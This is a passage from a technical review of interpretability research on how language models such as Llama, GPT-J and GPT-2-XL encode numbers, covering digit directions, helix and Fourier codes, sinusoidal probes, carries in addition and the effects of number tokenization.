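Levy and Geva also tested the Llama probes, which were trained only on numerals, on the words "zero" to "fifty". Accuracy peaked at 68.6% at layer 14. The digit directions therefore partly carry over to numbers written as words, although a word like "twenty-two" still names its tens and units separately.

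### Flipping a digit

To test whether Llama 3 8B uses these digits, Levy and Geva changed one of them in the state and looked at the answer. The prompt was a number plus zero, such as "375 + 0 =", which the model normally completes with the same number. At layer 3, they reversed the part of the number's state that lies along the probe's two directions and made it 19 times as long. Reversing a point on the circle turns it by 180°, or five digits. Flipping the tens digit should therefore turn 375 into 325, and 85 into 35.

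| Digit flipped | Exactly the intended number | Near hit |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

In an exact hit, the flipped digit changes by five and the other digits stay the same. The paper counts an answer as a near hit if it is closer to the intended number than it would be with the flipped digit off by one. For the units digit, only exact hits would meet that definition, so the 50% must include answers that were off by one.

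For comparison, pushing the state along a magnitude direction with Zhu and colleagues' method, but aiming at a specific number, gave the intended result in under 1% of cases. Replacing the number with a random one would do so in 0.1%. The digit directions clearly influence the answer, but at least 85% of the flips failed to produce the intended number.

Levy and Geva suggest that the model may hold the number in a second form, or that some information leaves the number's position before layer 3. Parity could be that second form. Adding five to a digit always switches it between odd and even, so if the flip left a separate parity signal unchanged, that signal would no longer match the new digit and could push the answer to a neighbouring value. Another doubt is that the edited states lie far outside the normal range, because Levy and Geva chose the factor of 19 as the largest value at which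 the model still answered with a number. A flip of the same size along two random directions would have been a stricter baseline than a random number.

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) provide separate causal evidence from within the addition computation. They identified groups of feed-forward neurons in Llama 3 8B that respond to the hundreds, tens or units digits of a problem, then replaced one group's activity with its activity from another addition. When they replaced the units group's activity, the answer took on the other problem's units digit and kept its own tens and hundreds digits in 51% of cases. The corresponding rates were 33% for the tens group and 68.5% for the hundreds group. These are large interventions, since about 60% of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of the groups.

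### String similarity and numerical distance

If a state encodes each digit in its own direction, the squared distance between two numbers of equal length grows with the number of digits that differ. This count usually equals the edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. Numbers with similar strings would therefore have similar states.

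In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models from 2024 to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They predicted the ratings from edit distance, which compares the numbers as strings of digits, and logarithmic distance, which compares their sizes. On average, logarithmic distance alone explained 61% of the variation, edit distance alone 21%, and the two together 73%. Labelling the numbers as strings raised the share explained by edit distance to 31%, while labelling them as integers lowered it to 16%.

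They used linear probes at the end of the prompt and found the same mixture in the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. Predictions from a probe trained on logarithmic distance had a correlation of 0.92 with that distance and 0.39 with edit distance. Predictions from a probe trained on edit distance had a correlation of 0.65 with edit distance and 0.53 with logarithmic distance. Some overlap is unavoidable, because numbers that share their first digit tend to be close by both measures.

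The mixture also affected decisions. In one problem, the models had to choose which of two test tubes, at 685 and 791 parts per million, had a concentration closer to 785. The string-like choice was 685. On three-digit problems of this kind, Llama 3.1 8B made the string-like choice 37% of the time and GPT-4o 0.02%. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) reports that in newer models that turn whole texts into vectors for search, similarity between numbers follows string overlap more closely than numerical distance.

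None of this requires a circular code. 75 and 35 are equally far from 85 in edit distance, while a circular code places 75 much closer. Comparing such pairs would help distinguish the two layouts.

### The carry in 47 + 38

So far the digits have mostly belonged to numbers in the prompt. The digits of an intermediate value have to be computed, and they need not become readable together. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, write column addition as a recursion. Let tᵢ be the sum of the input digits in column i and cᵢ the carry into it, with c₀ = 0. Then

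sᵢ = (tᵢ + cᵢ) mod 10

cᵢ₊₁ = ⌊(tᵢ + cᵢ) / 10⌋

where sᵢ is the digit of the result and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For 47 + 38, the units column gives t₀ = 7 + 8 = 15, so the digit is 5 and the carry is 1. The tens column gives t₁ = 4 + 3 = 7, and the carry raises it to 8.

The units digit depends only on 7 and 8, while the tens digit depends on all four input digits. A model that followed this recursion could hold the 5 while its tens digit was still 7, and a probe that read both digits at that layer would return 75. The neuron experiments in Llama 3 8B suggest that carries have a separate mechanism. When the units activity came from a problem with a carry, the units digit of the answer usually changed without the tens digit increasing by 1.

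The opposite order is also possible, because models write the 8 before the 5. To choose the 8, a model has to compute that 7 + 8 exceeds 9, but not that the sum ends in 5. *The Lookahead Limitation* tested this on sums of two three-digit numbers, using a separate probe for each digit just before the model began its answer. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which write one digit at a time, the probes recovered the hundreds digit with high accuracy and the tens digit less accurately. Accuracy for the units digit stayed below 0.24 at every layer. In Llama 3 8B, which writes all three digits as one token, the probes recovered all three.

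Depth matters as well as position. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) found that probes could read carries with nearly perfect accuracy by layer 19, while the accuracy of probes for the digits of the sum levelled off only after about layer 28. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) likewise describes states that show no clear separation by hundreds digit at layer 15 but form a visible circle at layer 25. Yan's probes for whole sums, however, were almost perfect from layer 19. They had to distinguish sums only within a narrow range, such as 500 to 509, where only the units digit varies, so they were in effect units-digit probes. A digit may therefore be readable within one range at an earlier layer than a single probe can read it across all ranges.

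An intermediate value therefore needs a separate probe and a separate score for each digit. If probes recover the tens digit from a state in 95% of cases and the units digit in 24%, and their errors are independent, they recover the whole number in about 23%. That score looks like a failure even though the tens digit can almost always be recovered. Each digit also needs its own baseline. Across all pairs of two-digit numbers that sum to less than 100, always guessing 9 for the tens digit of the sum is right 23% of the time, while the best fixed guess for the units digit is right 11% of the time.

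The tens score should also be reported separately for problems with and without a carry. Without a carry, the tens digit of the answer equals the sum of the tens column, so a probe trained only on such problems could have learned either. For 47 + 38, it would return 8 if it had learned the digit and 7 if it had learned the column sum. The same state may encode both. Wen and colleagues could read the last digit of the column sum with 98.6% accuracy, the carry with 96.8% and the correct digit with 94.9% from the final-layer state that produces one digit of a longer sum.

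## Periodic and helix codes and sinusoidal probes

A periodic code gives a number's position in several repeating cycles of different lengths. The mathematics comes from Fourier analysis, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves. If a quantity f has one value for each integer v from 0 to N − 1, then

f(v) = Σ [pₖ · cos(2πkv/N) + qₖ · sin(2πkv/N)]

where k runs over the whole numbers from 0 to N/2. Each term with k above 0 is a Fourier component with period T = N/k. For N = 100, the periods are 100, 50, 33.3, 25, 20 and so on, down to 2. The weights pₖ and qₖ measure how strongly f varies with that period.

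To look for a periodic code, researchers give a model every integer in a range and treat each entry of the hidden state as a function of the integer. They compute the weight of each period in each entry, then combine the sizes of these weights across all entries. A high total at period 10 means that part of the state follows a pattern that repeats every ten integers.

### One number on four circles

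The cosine and sine of one period are the coordinates of a point on a circle. The number v sits at an angle of 360° · v/T, and adding T to it leads back to the same point. A helix code combines several circles with a straight line:

h = a · v + Σ [b_T · cos(2πv/T) + c_T · sin(2πv/T)] + u + e

The vectors a, b_T and c_T are directions in the hidden state, and u and e are as before. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) proposed this form with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. With a single period, the state would trace a helix around the line. Without the term a · v, the formula describes a plain periodic code.

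| Period | Angle of 85 | Point for 85 | Angle of 86 | Step between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | (−1, 0) | 0° | 180° |
| 5 | 0° | (1, 0) | 72° | 72° |
| 10 | 180° | (−1, 0) | 216° | 36° |
| 100 | 306° | (0.59, −0.81) | 309.6° | 3.6° |

The circle of period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, the circle of period 10 gives the last digit, and the circle of period 100 gives the last two digits. The numbers 85 and 185 differ by 100, which is a multiple of all four periods, so they fall at the same point on every circle and only the straight line distinguishes them.

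The period-100 circle is in principle enough to identify any number below 100, but it is the most sensitive to error because neighbouring integers are only 3.6° apart. It tolerates errors of up to 1.8°, compared with 18° for the period-10 circle. A better method is to read the last digit from the period-10 circle, then use the period-100 circle only to choose among the numbers with that digit. If the last digit is 5, neighbouring candidates such as 75, 85 and 95 are 36° apart on the period-100 circle, so it can also tolerate an error of almost 18°.

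| Standard deviation of the angle errors | Last digit from period 10 | Number from period 100 alone | Number from both circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| 6° | 99.7% | 24% | 99.5% |
| 12° | 87% | 12% | 75% |

These figures assume independent, normally distributed errors of the same size on both circles. The same noise in the state causes smaller angle errors on a larger circle, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the circles in one model, GPT-J, roughly grew with the period. The period-100 circle would need about ten times the radius of the period-10 circle to separate neighbours equally well.

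### Waves in the answers of GPT-2-XL

The Fourier account of addition in pretrained language models goes back to Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) on additions of two numbers up to 260, and it then solved 99.74% of the held-out problems.

To see what each part of the model contributed, they multiplied the output of every attention module and feed-forward block by the model's output matrix. This gave a score for each possible answer from 0 to 520. The scores formed waves over the possible answers, and the strongest short periods were about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. For 15 + 93 = 108, the feed-forward block in layer 33 gave higher scores to even numbers.

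A wave that peaks at the right answer also peaks at every number a whole period away. Adding waves of several periods suppresses the false peaks. If the answer is 85 and the four periods of the helix have equal weight, a candidate k gets the score

s_k = Σ cos(2π(k − 85)/T)

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 75 or 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
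| 84 or 86 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 80 or 90 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The closest competing answers are 75 and 95, so a small disturbance of the long wave is most likely to make the answer off by 10. Zhou and colleagues found such errors in models they had only prompted. The error was a multiple of 10 in 93% of GPT-J's wrong answers, 73% of Phi-2's, 87% of PaLM-2's and all of GPT-4's. A model that represented each digit separately would also make these errors whenever it got only the units digit right.

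Wavy scores could partly reflect the output matrix instead of the modules themselves. A filtering experiment gives stronger evidence. Zhou and colleagues removed either the long or the short periods, with the dividing line just above 10, and measured the model's accuracy:

| Where they removed the waves | Without long periods | Without short periods |
|---|---|---|
| Attention modules | 99.1% | 78.4% |
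| Feed-forward blocks | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The type of error also depended on which periods were removed. Removing long periods from the feed-forward blocks gave answers that were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Removing short periods from the attention modules gave answers that were off by less than 6. The model therefore used long waves to approximate the answer and short ones to get the last digit right. The longest wave has a period of 520, so its phase changes by only 0.7° from one integer to the next, and Zhou and colleagues argue that a model can't place its peak exactly.

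The waves came from pretraining on ordinary text. The number embeddings of pretrained GPT-2-XL already had peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The same architecture trained on addition from random weights developed no such peaks and reached 94.44% accuracy. The smaller GPT-2 reached 53.95% when trained from random weights, but 100% when it started with pretrained number embeddings that stayed fixed during training.

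### A helix fitted to three models

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models solved 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them, respectively. In GPT-J, the Fourier components of the states after the first layer peaked at periods 2, 5 and 10. The peak at period 2 appeared when the analysis covered 360 integers and vanished when it covered 361, so such a spectrum depends on the chosen range. Kantamneni and Tegmark added period 100 partly because its component was large and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

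Their fit predicts the state from the number, the reverse of what a probe does. They reduced the states to 100 principal components and fitted these by linear regression on the nine terms of the helix, which are v itself and a cosine and sine for each period. The sine of period 2 is zero for every integer, so only eight terms contribute to the fit.

A good fit doesn't show that the model uses the helix, so they turned to activation patching. They ran the model on a problem with a different first number, replaced that number's state with the fitted helix state for the original number, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. They compared the helix with the actual state, with the first nine principal components and with a polynomial of nine terms. The table gives the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J:

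| Task | Actual state | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Is a odd or even? | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix restored 86% of the effect of the actual state, and the polynomial restored 37%. On three other tasks, the principal components did better than the helix, so the states contain something useful that the helix leaves out. For division by 5, where the last digit matters less, the polynomial did exactly as well as the helix.

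Several controls make overfitting unlikely. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still beat the principal components on the other 20%. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect on the answers. Removing the helix directions from the state did about as much damage as removing the whole state.

The circles matter more than the line in these results. The same fit without the line scored 6.83 on addition, close to the full helix's 7.21. This comparison probably understates the line's contribution, because between 0 and 99 the sine with period 100 accounts for 61% of the variation in v and can partly replace the line.

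At the last token of the problem, a helix for the sum a + b fitted the states well. At some layers of GPT-J, patching with its nine terms worked better than patching with 27 principal components. For 47 + 38, the state at that token would hold the helix of 85. Its angles are the sums of the angles for 47 and 38. At period 10, 252° + 288° = 540°, which is the same as 180°, the position of 5. At period 100, 169.2° + 136.8° = 306°, the position of 85, and no separate carry is needed.

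Kantamneni and Tegmark traced these steps in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices of the two inputs to the last token. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. They could not isolate how the blocks add the angles, but they suspect a trigonometric identity:

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

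A linear probe can add two magnitudes by itself, but it can't add two angles, because this identity requires multiplication. If the inputs are independent and spread evenly over whole periods, a linear probe for the sum's point on a circle has an R² of zero when the state holds only copies of the inputs. With such inputs, a high R² is therefore much better evidence that the model computed the sum than a high R² from a linear probe for the sum's magnitude.

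The evidence for the sum's helix was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama's feed-forward blocks, which are designed differently, allow other methods of addition.

They also tested why a model might represent numbers on circles rather than a line. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number states, with an R² of 0.997, and added numbers by adding their points on the line. For sums below 100, the number closest to the result was correct in less than 20% of cases, whereas GPT-J was correct in more than 80%.

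### Separating a helix from digits

The helix and the digit code use the same circle for the last digit but represent the tens differently. In the digit code, the tens digit stays at the same point on its circle from 70 to 79 and jumps by 36° at 80. On the helix's period-100 circle, the angle changes by 3.6° at every step, including from 79 to 80.

A successful period-100 probe does not settle the question. Suppose the state holds only separate codes for the tens and units digits. The best that a linear probe for a longer period can do is to return one point for each tens digit, the average of the ten target points. Its R² is

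R² = [sin(10π/T) / (10 · sin(π/T))]²

for numbers spread evenly from 0 to 99.

| Period of the target | Highest R² from separate digits |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.41 |

An R² of 0.95 at period 100 is therefore compatible with either code, but an R² of 0.6 at period 20 would rule out a code that only sums a separate part for each digit.

The periods that probes recover don't settle whether a model encodes a number as a whole or digit by digit, either. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained separate linear probes for the sine and cosine of the sum, at every period from 1 to 150, on the last token of additions in Llama 3.1 8B. The probes were reliable at periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports peaks at the same periods except 100, in that model and in further-trained versions of it. A whole-number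 helix could have these periods, but so could separate digits. If the model placed each digit on circles of period 2, 5 and 10, the units digit would produce those periods and the tens digit would produce 20, 50 and 100.

Fu and colleagues proved that a spectrum's total strength at period 10 and its fractions (5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2) depends only on how far apart the average states of the ten last digits lie, so any arrangement with the same spread gives the same total. The individual peaks do contain some information about the arrangement. If each digit had its own direction, with equal lengths, all five periods would be equally strong. Zhou and colleagues don't list 10/3 among their peaks, which counts against that layout.

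The jump at 80 suggests a direct test, which is to train a linear probe for the period-100 circle, apply it to numbers outside its training set, and measure the turn between each integer and the next. If the model uses a helix, every turn should be 3.6°. If it encodes the digits separately, there should be no turn within a decade and a 36° turn whenever the tens digit changes. If the state contains both codes, the turns within a decade will lie between 0° and 3.6°.

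Numbers from 100 to 999 suit this test better than those below 100. Between 0 and 99, a probe for the sine of period 100 could rely on a direction that encodes magnitude, which also grows by small steps within each group of ten. The correlation between the number and this sine is 0.78 below 100 but only about 0.09 from 100 to 999. The larger range also has 89 changes of the tens digit, so noise in single angles averages out.

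Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a similar experiment, in which they fitted a period-100 helix to all numbers below 100 that do not end in 3, then projected 3, 13 and so on up to 93 onto it. Each number landed roughly in the right place. For example, 93 fell between 89 and 95. This favours a smooth circle, because if the model represented the digits separately, 93 would land on the same spot as 95. But they judged the positions by eye, and in this range a magnitude direction could have helped place the numbers.

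Work on single neurons has so far revealed more about the units digit than about the tens. Feucht and colleagues found 28 feed-forward neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that fall into groups by period, with each group computing the sum's position on its own circle. Switching off all 28 reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. On questions such as which month comes six months after August, switching off only the two period-2 neurons moved probability towards neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. The sum of waves for 85 predicts this shift, because removing period 2 shrinks 85's lead over 84 and 86 from 2.88 to 0.88.

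The findings on GPT-2-XL do not fully extend to Llama 3.1 8B. Attention modules supplied most of the short waves in GPT-2-XL, while a few feed-forward neurons compute them in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Four probes on the same embeddings

Kadlčík and colleagues compared four probes on the number embeddings of Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each of these models has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999. With x for the embedding, the probes are

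linear: v̂ = w·x + b

logarithmic: v̂ = exp(w·x + b) − 1

binary: s_k = (V·β(k)) · (W·x)

sinusoidal: s_k = (V·σ(k)) · (W·x)

The binary and sinusoidal probes are classifiers, and s_k is the score of the integer k. In the binary probe, β(k) lists the binary digits of k, so β(85) is 1010101 with leading zeros. In the sinusoidal probe, σ(k) lists sines and cosines of k at fixed frequencies. The matrix W compresses the embedding to 100 numbers, and V converts the list for k into another 100 numbers, which the probe compares with the compressed embedding.

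When 85 falls in the held-out part of the 20-part test, the probe learns W and V from other integers. It then computes σ(85) and checks whether the embedding of 85 matches σ(85) better than any of the other 999 lists.

The sinusoidal probe was the most accurate on almost every model, and nearly perfect on most. On Llama 3 1B it got only 0, 4, 977 and 999 wrong. The binary probe is the most informative comparison, because it differs from the sinusoidal probe only in its label list. The linear and logarithmic probes have a harder task, because a small error in the predicted value can make it round to the wrong number.

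Misread embeddings were also linked to wrong sums. In the addition test for Llama 3 1B, the inputs ran from 1 to 499. The number 4 was the only one of these that the probe misread, and it appeared in about 0.4% of the problems but 4.6% of the model's errors. Kadlčík and colleagues then adjusted all four misread embeddings until the probe read them correctly. The error rate on problems involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0% for addition and from 8.5% to 7.7% for multiplication. They describe the experiment as anecdotal in scale.

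OLMo 2 32B is the exception. The sinusoidal probe performed poorly on its embeddings, and a plot of their principal components also shows little regularity. Yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. It must be able to tell the numbers apart, so the probe's low score reflects a mismatch between the probe and the way the model encodes numbers.

### A probe that learns its frequencies

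Embeddings are only the input to the first layer. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended the method to the hidden states of six models from the same three families. They also changed the probe. In the earlier version, V can mix many fixed waves into each of the 100 features. The new version gives each feature j one wave and learns its amplitude, phase and frequency:

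s_k = Σ aⱼ · sin(φⱼ + fⱼ · k) · (W·x)ⱼ

A feature with fⱼ = 36° has a period of 10. A penalty on the amplitudes favors a probe with few waves.

Štefánik and colleagues trained the probes on numbers in natural text, such as recipes, legal documents, mathematical word problems and medical codes, and tested them on numbers absent from the training set. Averaged over the models, both sinusoidal probes were more than 80% accurate at all but two points in the network. Most of the weaker results came from the first and last layers, where the probes spread their weights over many features. In the middle layers, a few features were enough. A probe trained on all layers but one was close to 100% accurate on the missing layer if it was a middle layer. Such a shared probe would avoid the need for a separate one at each layer when an intermediate value could appear at any depth. Much of this consistency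 across layers comes from each layer adding to the existing state, so it may be weaker for a value that the model has only just computed.

In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on natural text also worked on artificial arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did not work on natural text. The magnitude probes of Yuchi and colleagues had a similar weakness when trained on one prompt format. States from bare sums such as "47 + 38 =" would therefore be poor training data for a probe used on a word problem about pens.

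Štefánik and colleagues also trained probes to predict the result of a calculation from the states before the model answers. The table shows how often the earlier sinusoidal probe found the correct result at one or more layers of Llama 3.2 3B:

| Operation | Model's own accuracy | Probe misses the result when the model is right | Probe finds the result when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 100% | 1.4% | no errors to test |
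| Subtraction | 99.8% | 0.03% | 56.8% |
| Multiplication | 90.4% | 26.1% | 26.3% |
| Division | 5.9% | 5.9% | 94.4% |

This probe almost never misses a sum or difference that the model goes on to write, so a failure to find one would be informative. A failure is much less informative for products, because the probe misses about a quarter of those the model goes on to write. The new probe read products with more than 80% accuracy.

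In the division row, the model was nearly always wrong, yet the probe found the correct quotient in 94.4% of those cases. The model may compute quotients but fail to write them. However, the probe is counted as correct if it succeeds at any layer, which gives it many chances, and it can score well just by learning which quotients are common. A baseline that guesses the most frequent quotients would help separate these explanations.

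Štefánik and colleagues also used the probes to correct wrong answers. They shifted the states behind those answers towards patterns that the probes decode as the correct result, which fixed up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. These figures are optimistic because the team chose the best strength of the shift separately for each layer and operation, but the corrections show that later layers can turn the probe's pattern into an answer.

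When Štefánik and colleagues applied the new probe to days and months, the errors always fell on the first item of the list, even after they reversed the order. They suspect that the formula handles that item's label, 0, badly. An experimenter whose intermediate values include 0 should score that value separately, or start the labels at a different number and check whether the error moves.

### Structure in the probe or in the state

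A sinusoidal probe has waves built into its labels, and Kadlčík and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on an assumed structure. That assumption alone can't explain the probe's accuracy, because the same probe with the same label waves scored zero on shuffled embeddings. For the probe to identify the embedding of 85, that embedding must be related in a regular way to those of other integers. The probe's failure on OLMo 2 32B confirms that it does not find this regularity everywhere.

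The controls are much less informative about the form of the regularity. Shuffling destroys an ordering by size or a pattern of digits as thoroughly as it destroys waves. A classifier with enough waves can also read codes that aren't made of waves, because any function of the last digit is a sum of waves with periods 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2, plus a constant. High accuracy therefore supports a sinusoidal code only when compared with the accuracy of other probes of the same design.

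The binary probe is a weak comparison for this purpose, since ordinary text seldom writes numbers in base 2. A decimal probe would be a stronger one. Its labels would have 30 entries, ten for each digit place, and the label for 485 would mark 4 in the hundreds, 8 in the tens and 5 in the units. It could also identify integers it wasn't trained on, because every digit occurs in many other numbers. If it did as well as the sinusoidal probe, the results would give no reason to prefer sinusoids to digits. If it did worse, the embeddings would have to contain relations that separate digits miss, such as the closeness of 79 and 80.

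The probe with learned frequencies provides some evidence of this kind. In the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B, it needs only a few waves. A tens digit that jumps at every multiple of ten would require many, because a sum of waves can reproduce a sharp step only if it includes many waves with short periods. The argument is weaker for OLMo 2 7B and the largest Phi 4 model, where the probe needed more features. Štefánik and colleagues excluded models with more than 30 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether OLMo 2 32B converts its irregular embeddings into waves in later layers.

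Interventions test whether a model uses the waves that a probe finds. Feucht and colleagues used probes they had trained on plain addition to change the sum that a model computes as an intermediate value in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answer changed to the month, day or hour that fits the new sum. They had to make the circles ten times their normal size, which they take as a sign that the waves alone may not fully control the later layers.

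*Beyond the Readout* (2026) warns against extending this result to other models. It reports that changing the waves in Llama 3.1 8B made the intended number the top prediction in 52% of trials. In Gemma 4 12B, the same method succeeded in about 5%, close to chance, at every layer and position tested. The study also searched directly for the directions that control the answer. In Llama, the 11 directions closest to the waves produced about 84% of the full effect. In Gemma, the corresponding 11 produced about 23%, and the full effect appeared only when they were combined with 11 others that lie outside the visible waves.

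## How tokenization decides where a number can be read

Kadlčík and colleagues probed the embeddings of the integers from 0 to 999, each of which is a single token in the models they studied. Models such as Llama 3 split larger numbers into several tokens, and Mistral 7B splits even 47. The designer of a probe has to know how the model splits numbers, because the split determines which token positions can hold the whole value.

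### Four ways to split a number

Most tokenizers use byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Without a special rule for digits, the results are haphazard. GPT-3's vocabulary, for example, has a token for 710 but none for 711, as Singh and Strouse point out in *Tokenization counts* (2024). GPT-2 has single tokens for only 819 of the integers below 1,000. Many later tokenizers follow a fixed rule:

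| Scheme | Example models | 85 | 1234567 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule for digits | GPT-3, GPT-J, the first OLMo | varies | varies |
| One token per digit | Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma 2, Qwen 2 | 8 / 5 | 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 / 6 / 7 |
| Up to three digits, from the left | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 | 85 | 123 / 456 / 7 |
| Up to three digits, from the right | Trinity Large | 85 | 1 / 234 / 567 |

Models in the same family can tokenize numbers differently. Llama 2 has one token per digit, while Llama 3 has one for every integer from 0 to 999. The first OLMo had no rule for digits, but Kadlčík and colleagues confirm that OLMo 2 has the same thousand number tokens as Llama 3 and Phi 4. The Qwen family appears to be more consistent. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes Qwen models in general as using one token per digit, which would include Qwen2.5.

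*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) surveys 120 papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025. Only about 10% reported how their models split numbers into tokens, and 69% compared models that split numbers differently without mentioning the difference.

### One token, several place values

With a left split, the contribution of a token to the number depends on how many digits follow it:

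| Number | Left split | Contribution of the token 123 | Right split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 | 123 | 123 | 123 |
| 1234 | 123 / 4 | 1,230 | 1 / 234 |
| 12345 | 123 / 45 | 12,300 | 12 / 345 |
| 123456 | 123 / 456 | 123,000 | 123 / 456 |
| 1234567 | 123 / 456 / 7 | 1,230,000 | 1 / 234 / 567 |

When an n-digit number is split into three-digit chunks from the left, the j-th full chunk has a place value of 10^(n − 3j). Splitting from the right allows fewer place values, because they are always powers of 1,000. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) points out that a chunk is still ambiguous, since 123 can mean 123, 123,000 or 123,000,000.

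Singh and Strouse showed that the direction in which a tokenizer splits digits affects arithmetic. They had the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 add numbers with seven to nine digits. These models normally split numbers from the left, but commas after every third digit from the right force a split from the right. With the commas, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Other separators, such as #, worked about as well, so the commas' familiarity does not explain the gain.

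One of their examples shows what goes wrong:

| | Left split | Right split |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 / 208 / 0 | 8 / 302 / 080 |
| Second number | 352 / 945 / 6 | 3 / 529 / 456 |
| Sum | 118 / 315 / 36 | 11 / 831 / 536 |

In the right split, each chunk of the answer is the sum of the two chunks above it, plus any carry. In the left split, adding the first chunks and a carry gives 830 + 352 + 1 = 1183, which is one digit too long for a token, so its final 3 becomes the first digit of the next chunk, 315.

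GPT-3.5 failed at this digit. When the answer was longer than both inputs, its accuracy with the left split was 8.25%. In nearly all its wrong answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. The number of carries made no clear difference. The gap between the two splits was smaller in GPT-4 but widened again in GPT-4 Turbo.

Some later developers split numbers into chunks from the right. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, cite Singh and Strouse as the reason but report no comparison of the two directions in their own model. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* cites controlled experiments from 2024 in which single-digit tokens consistently gave better arithmetic than larger chunks.

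The example shows that the chunks of a sum may not match the chunks of its inputs. If 11,831,536 were an intermediate value, a probe for its first chunk would need the label 118 under one split and 11 under the other. Digit labels avoid this choice because the digits are the same under both splits.

### Where a written number is complete

At the token 123 in 1234567, the model has not yet received the digits 4567, so the state there can hold 123 but not the number's size. The state can hold the whole value only from the number's last token onward. For 47, the last token is 47 itself in Llama 3 and 7 in Mistral, which splits the number into digits.

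The last token of a number may not show that the number has ended. In a model with one token per digit, a 7 after a 4 could be the end of 47 or the middle of 478. With a left split, a chunk of one or two digits always ends the number, but a full chunk may be followed by more digits. The next token shows whether the number has ended, so a search for the best position to probe should include the token after the number.

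The model also needs some layers to move information from a number's earlier tokens to its last one, so Levy and Geva left the first few layers out of their averages. In Llama 3, the numbers from 1,000 to 1,999 in their data all end in a single-digit token, which by itself contains only the units digit, so information about the other three digits has to reach it through attention.

An embedding probe cannot use that transfer, because it reads vectors from before the first layer. The sinusoidal probe of Kadlčík and colleagues could at best return 123, 456 and 7 when applied to 1234567 in Llama 3.1. Its near-perfect accuracy is therefore for individual chunks, and does not show whether the model combines them. The same kind of probe would return only single digits in Mistral.

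The tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has a token for every string of one, two or three digits, 1,110 in all. Of these, 110 are strings such as 080 and 007 that begin with a zero and are not the usual way to write an integer. They occur inside longer numbers, so a probe trained only on the tokens for 0 to 999 should be tested on them separately.

The last token of a longer number can also make a probe look better than it is. Fu and colleagues trained linear probes on the middle-layer state at the last token of numbers up to 999,999. Each probe predicted the remainder after division by some number, such as 100 for the last two digits. They report κ, a version of accuracy that is 0 at chance and 100% for a perfect probe:

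| Model | Last digit | Last two digits | Last three digits | Remainder after division by 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 98.1% | −1.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 98.1% | 96.3% | 88.4% | −0.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.1% | 98.5% | 92.1% | −0.5% |

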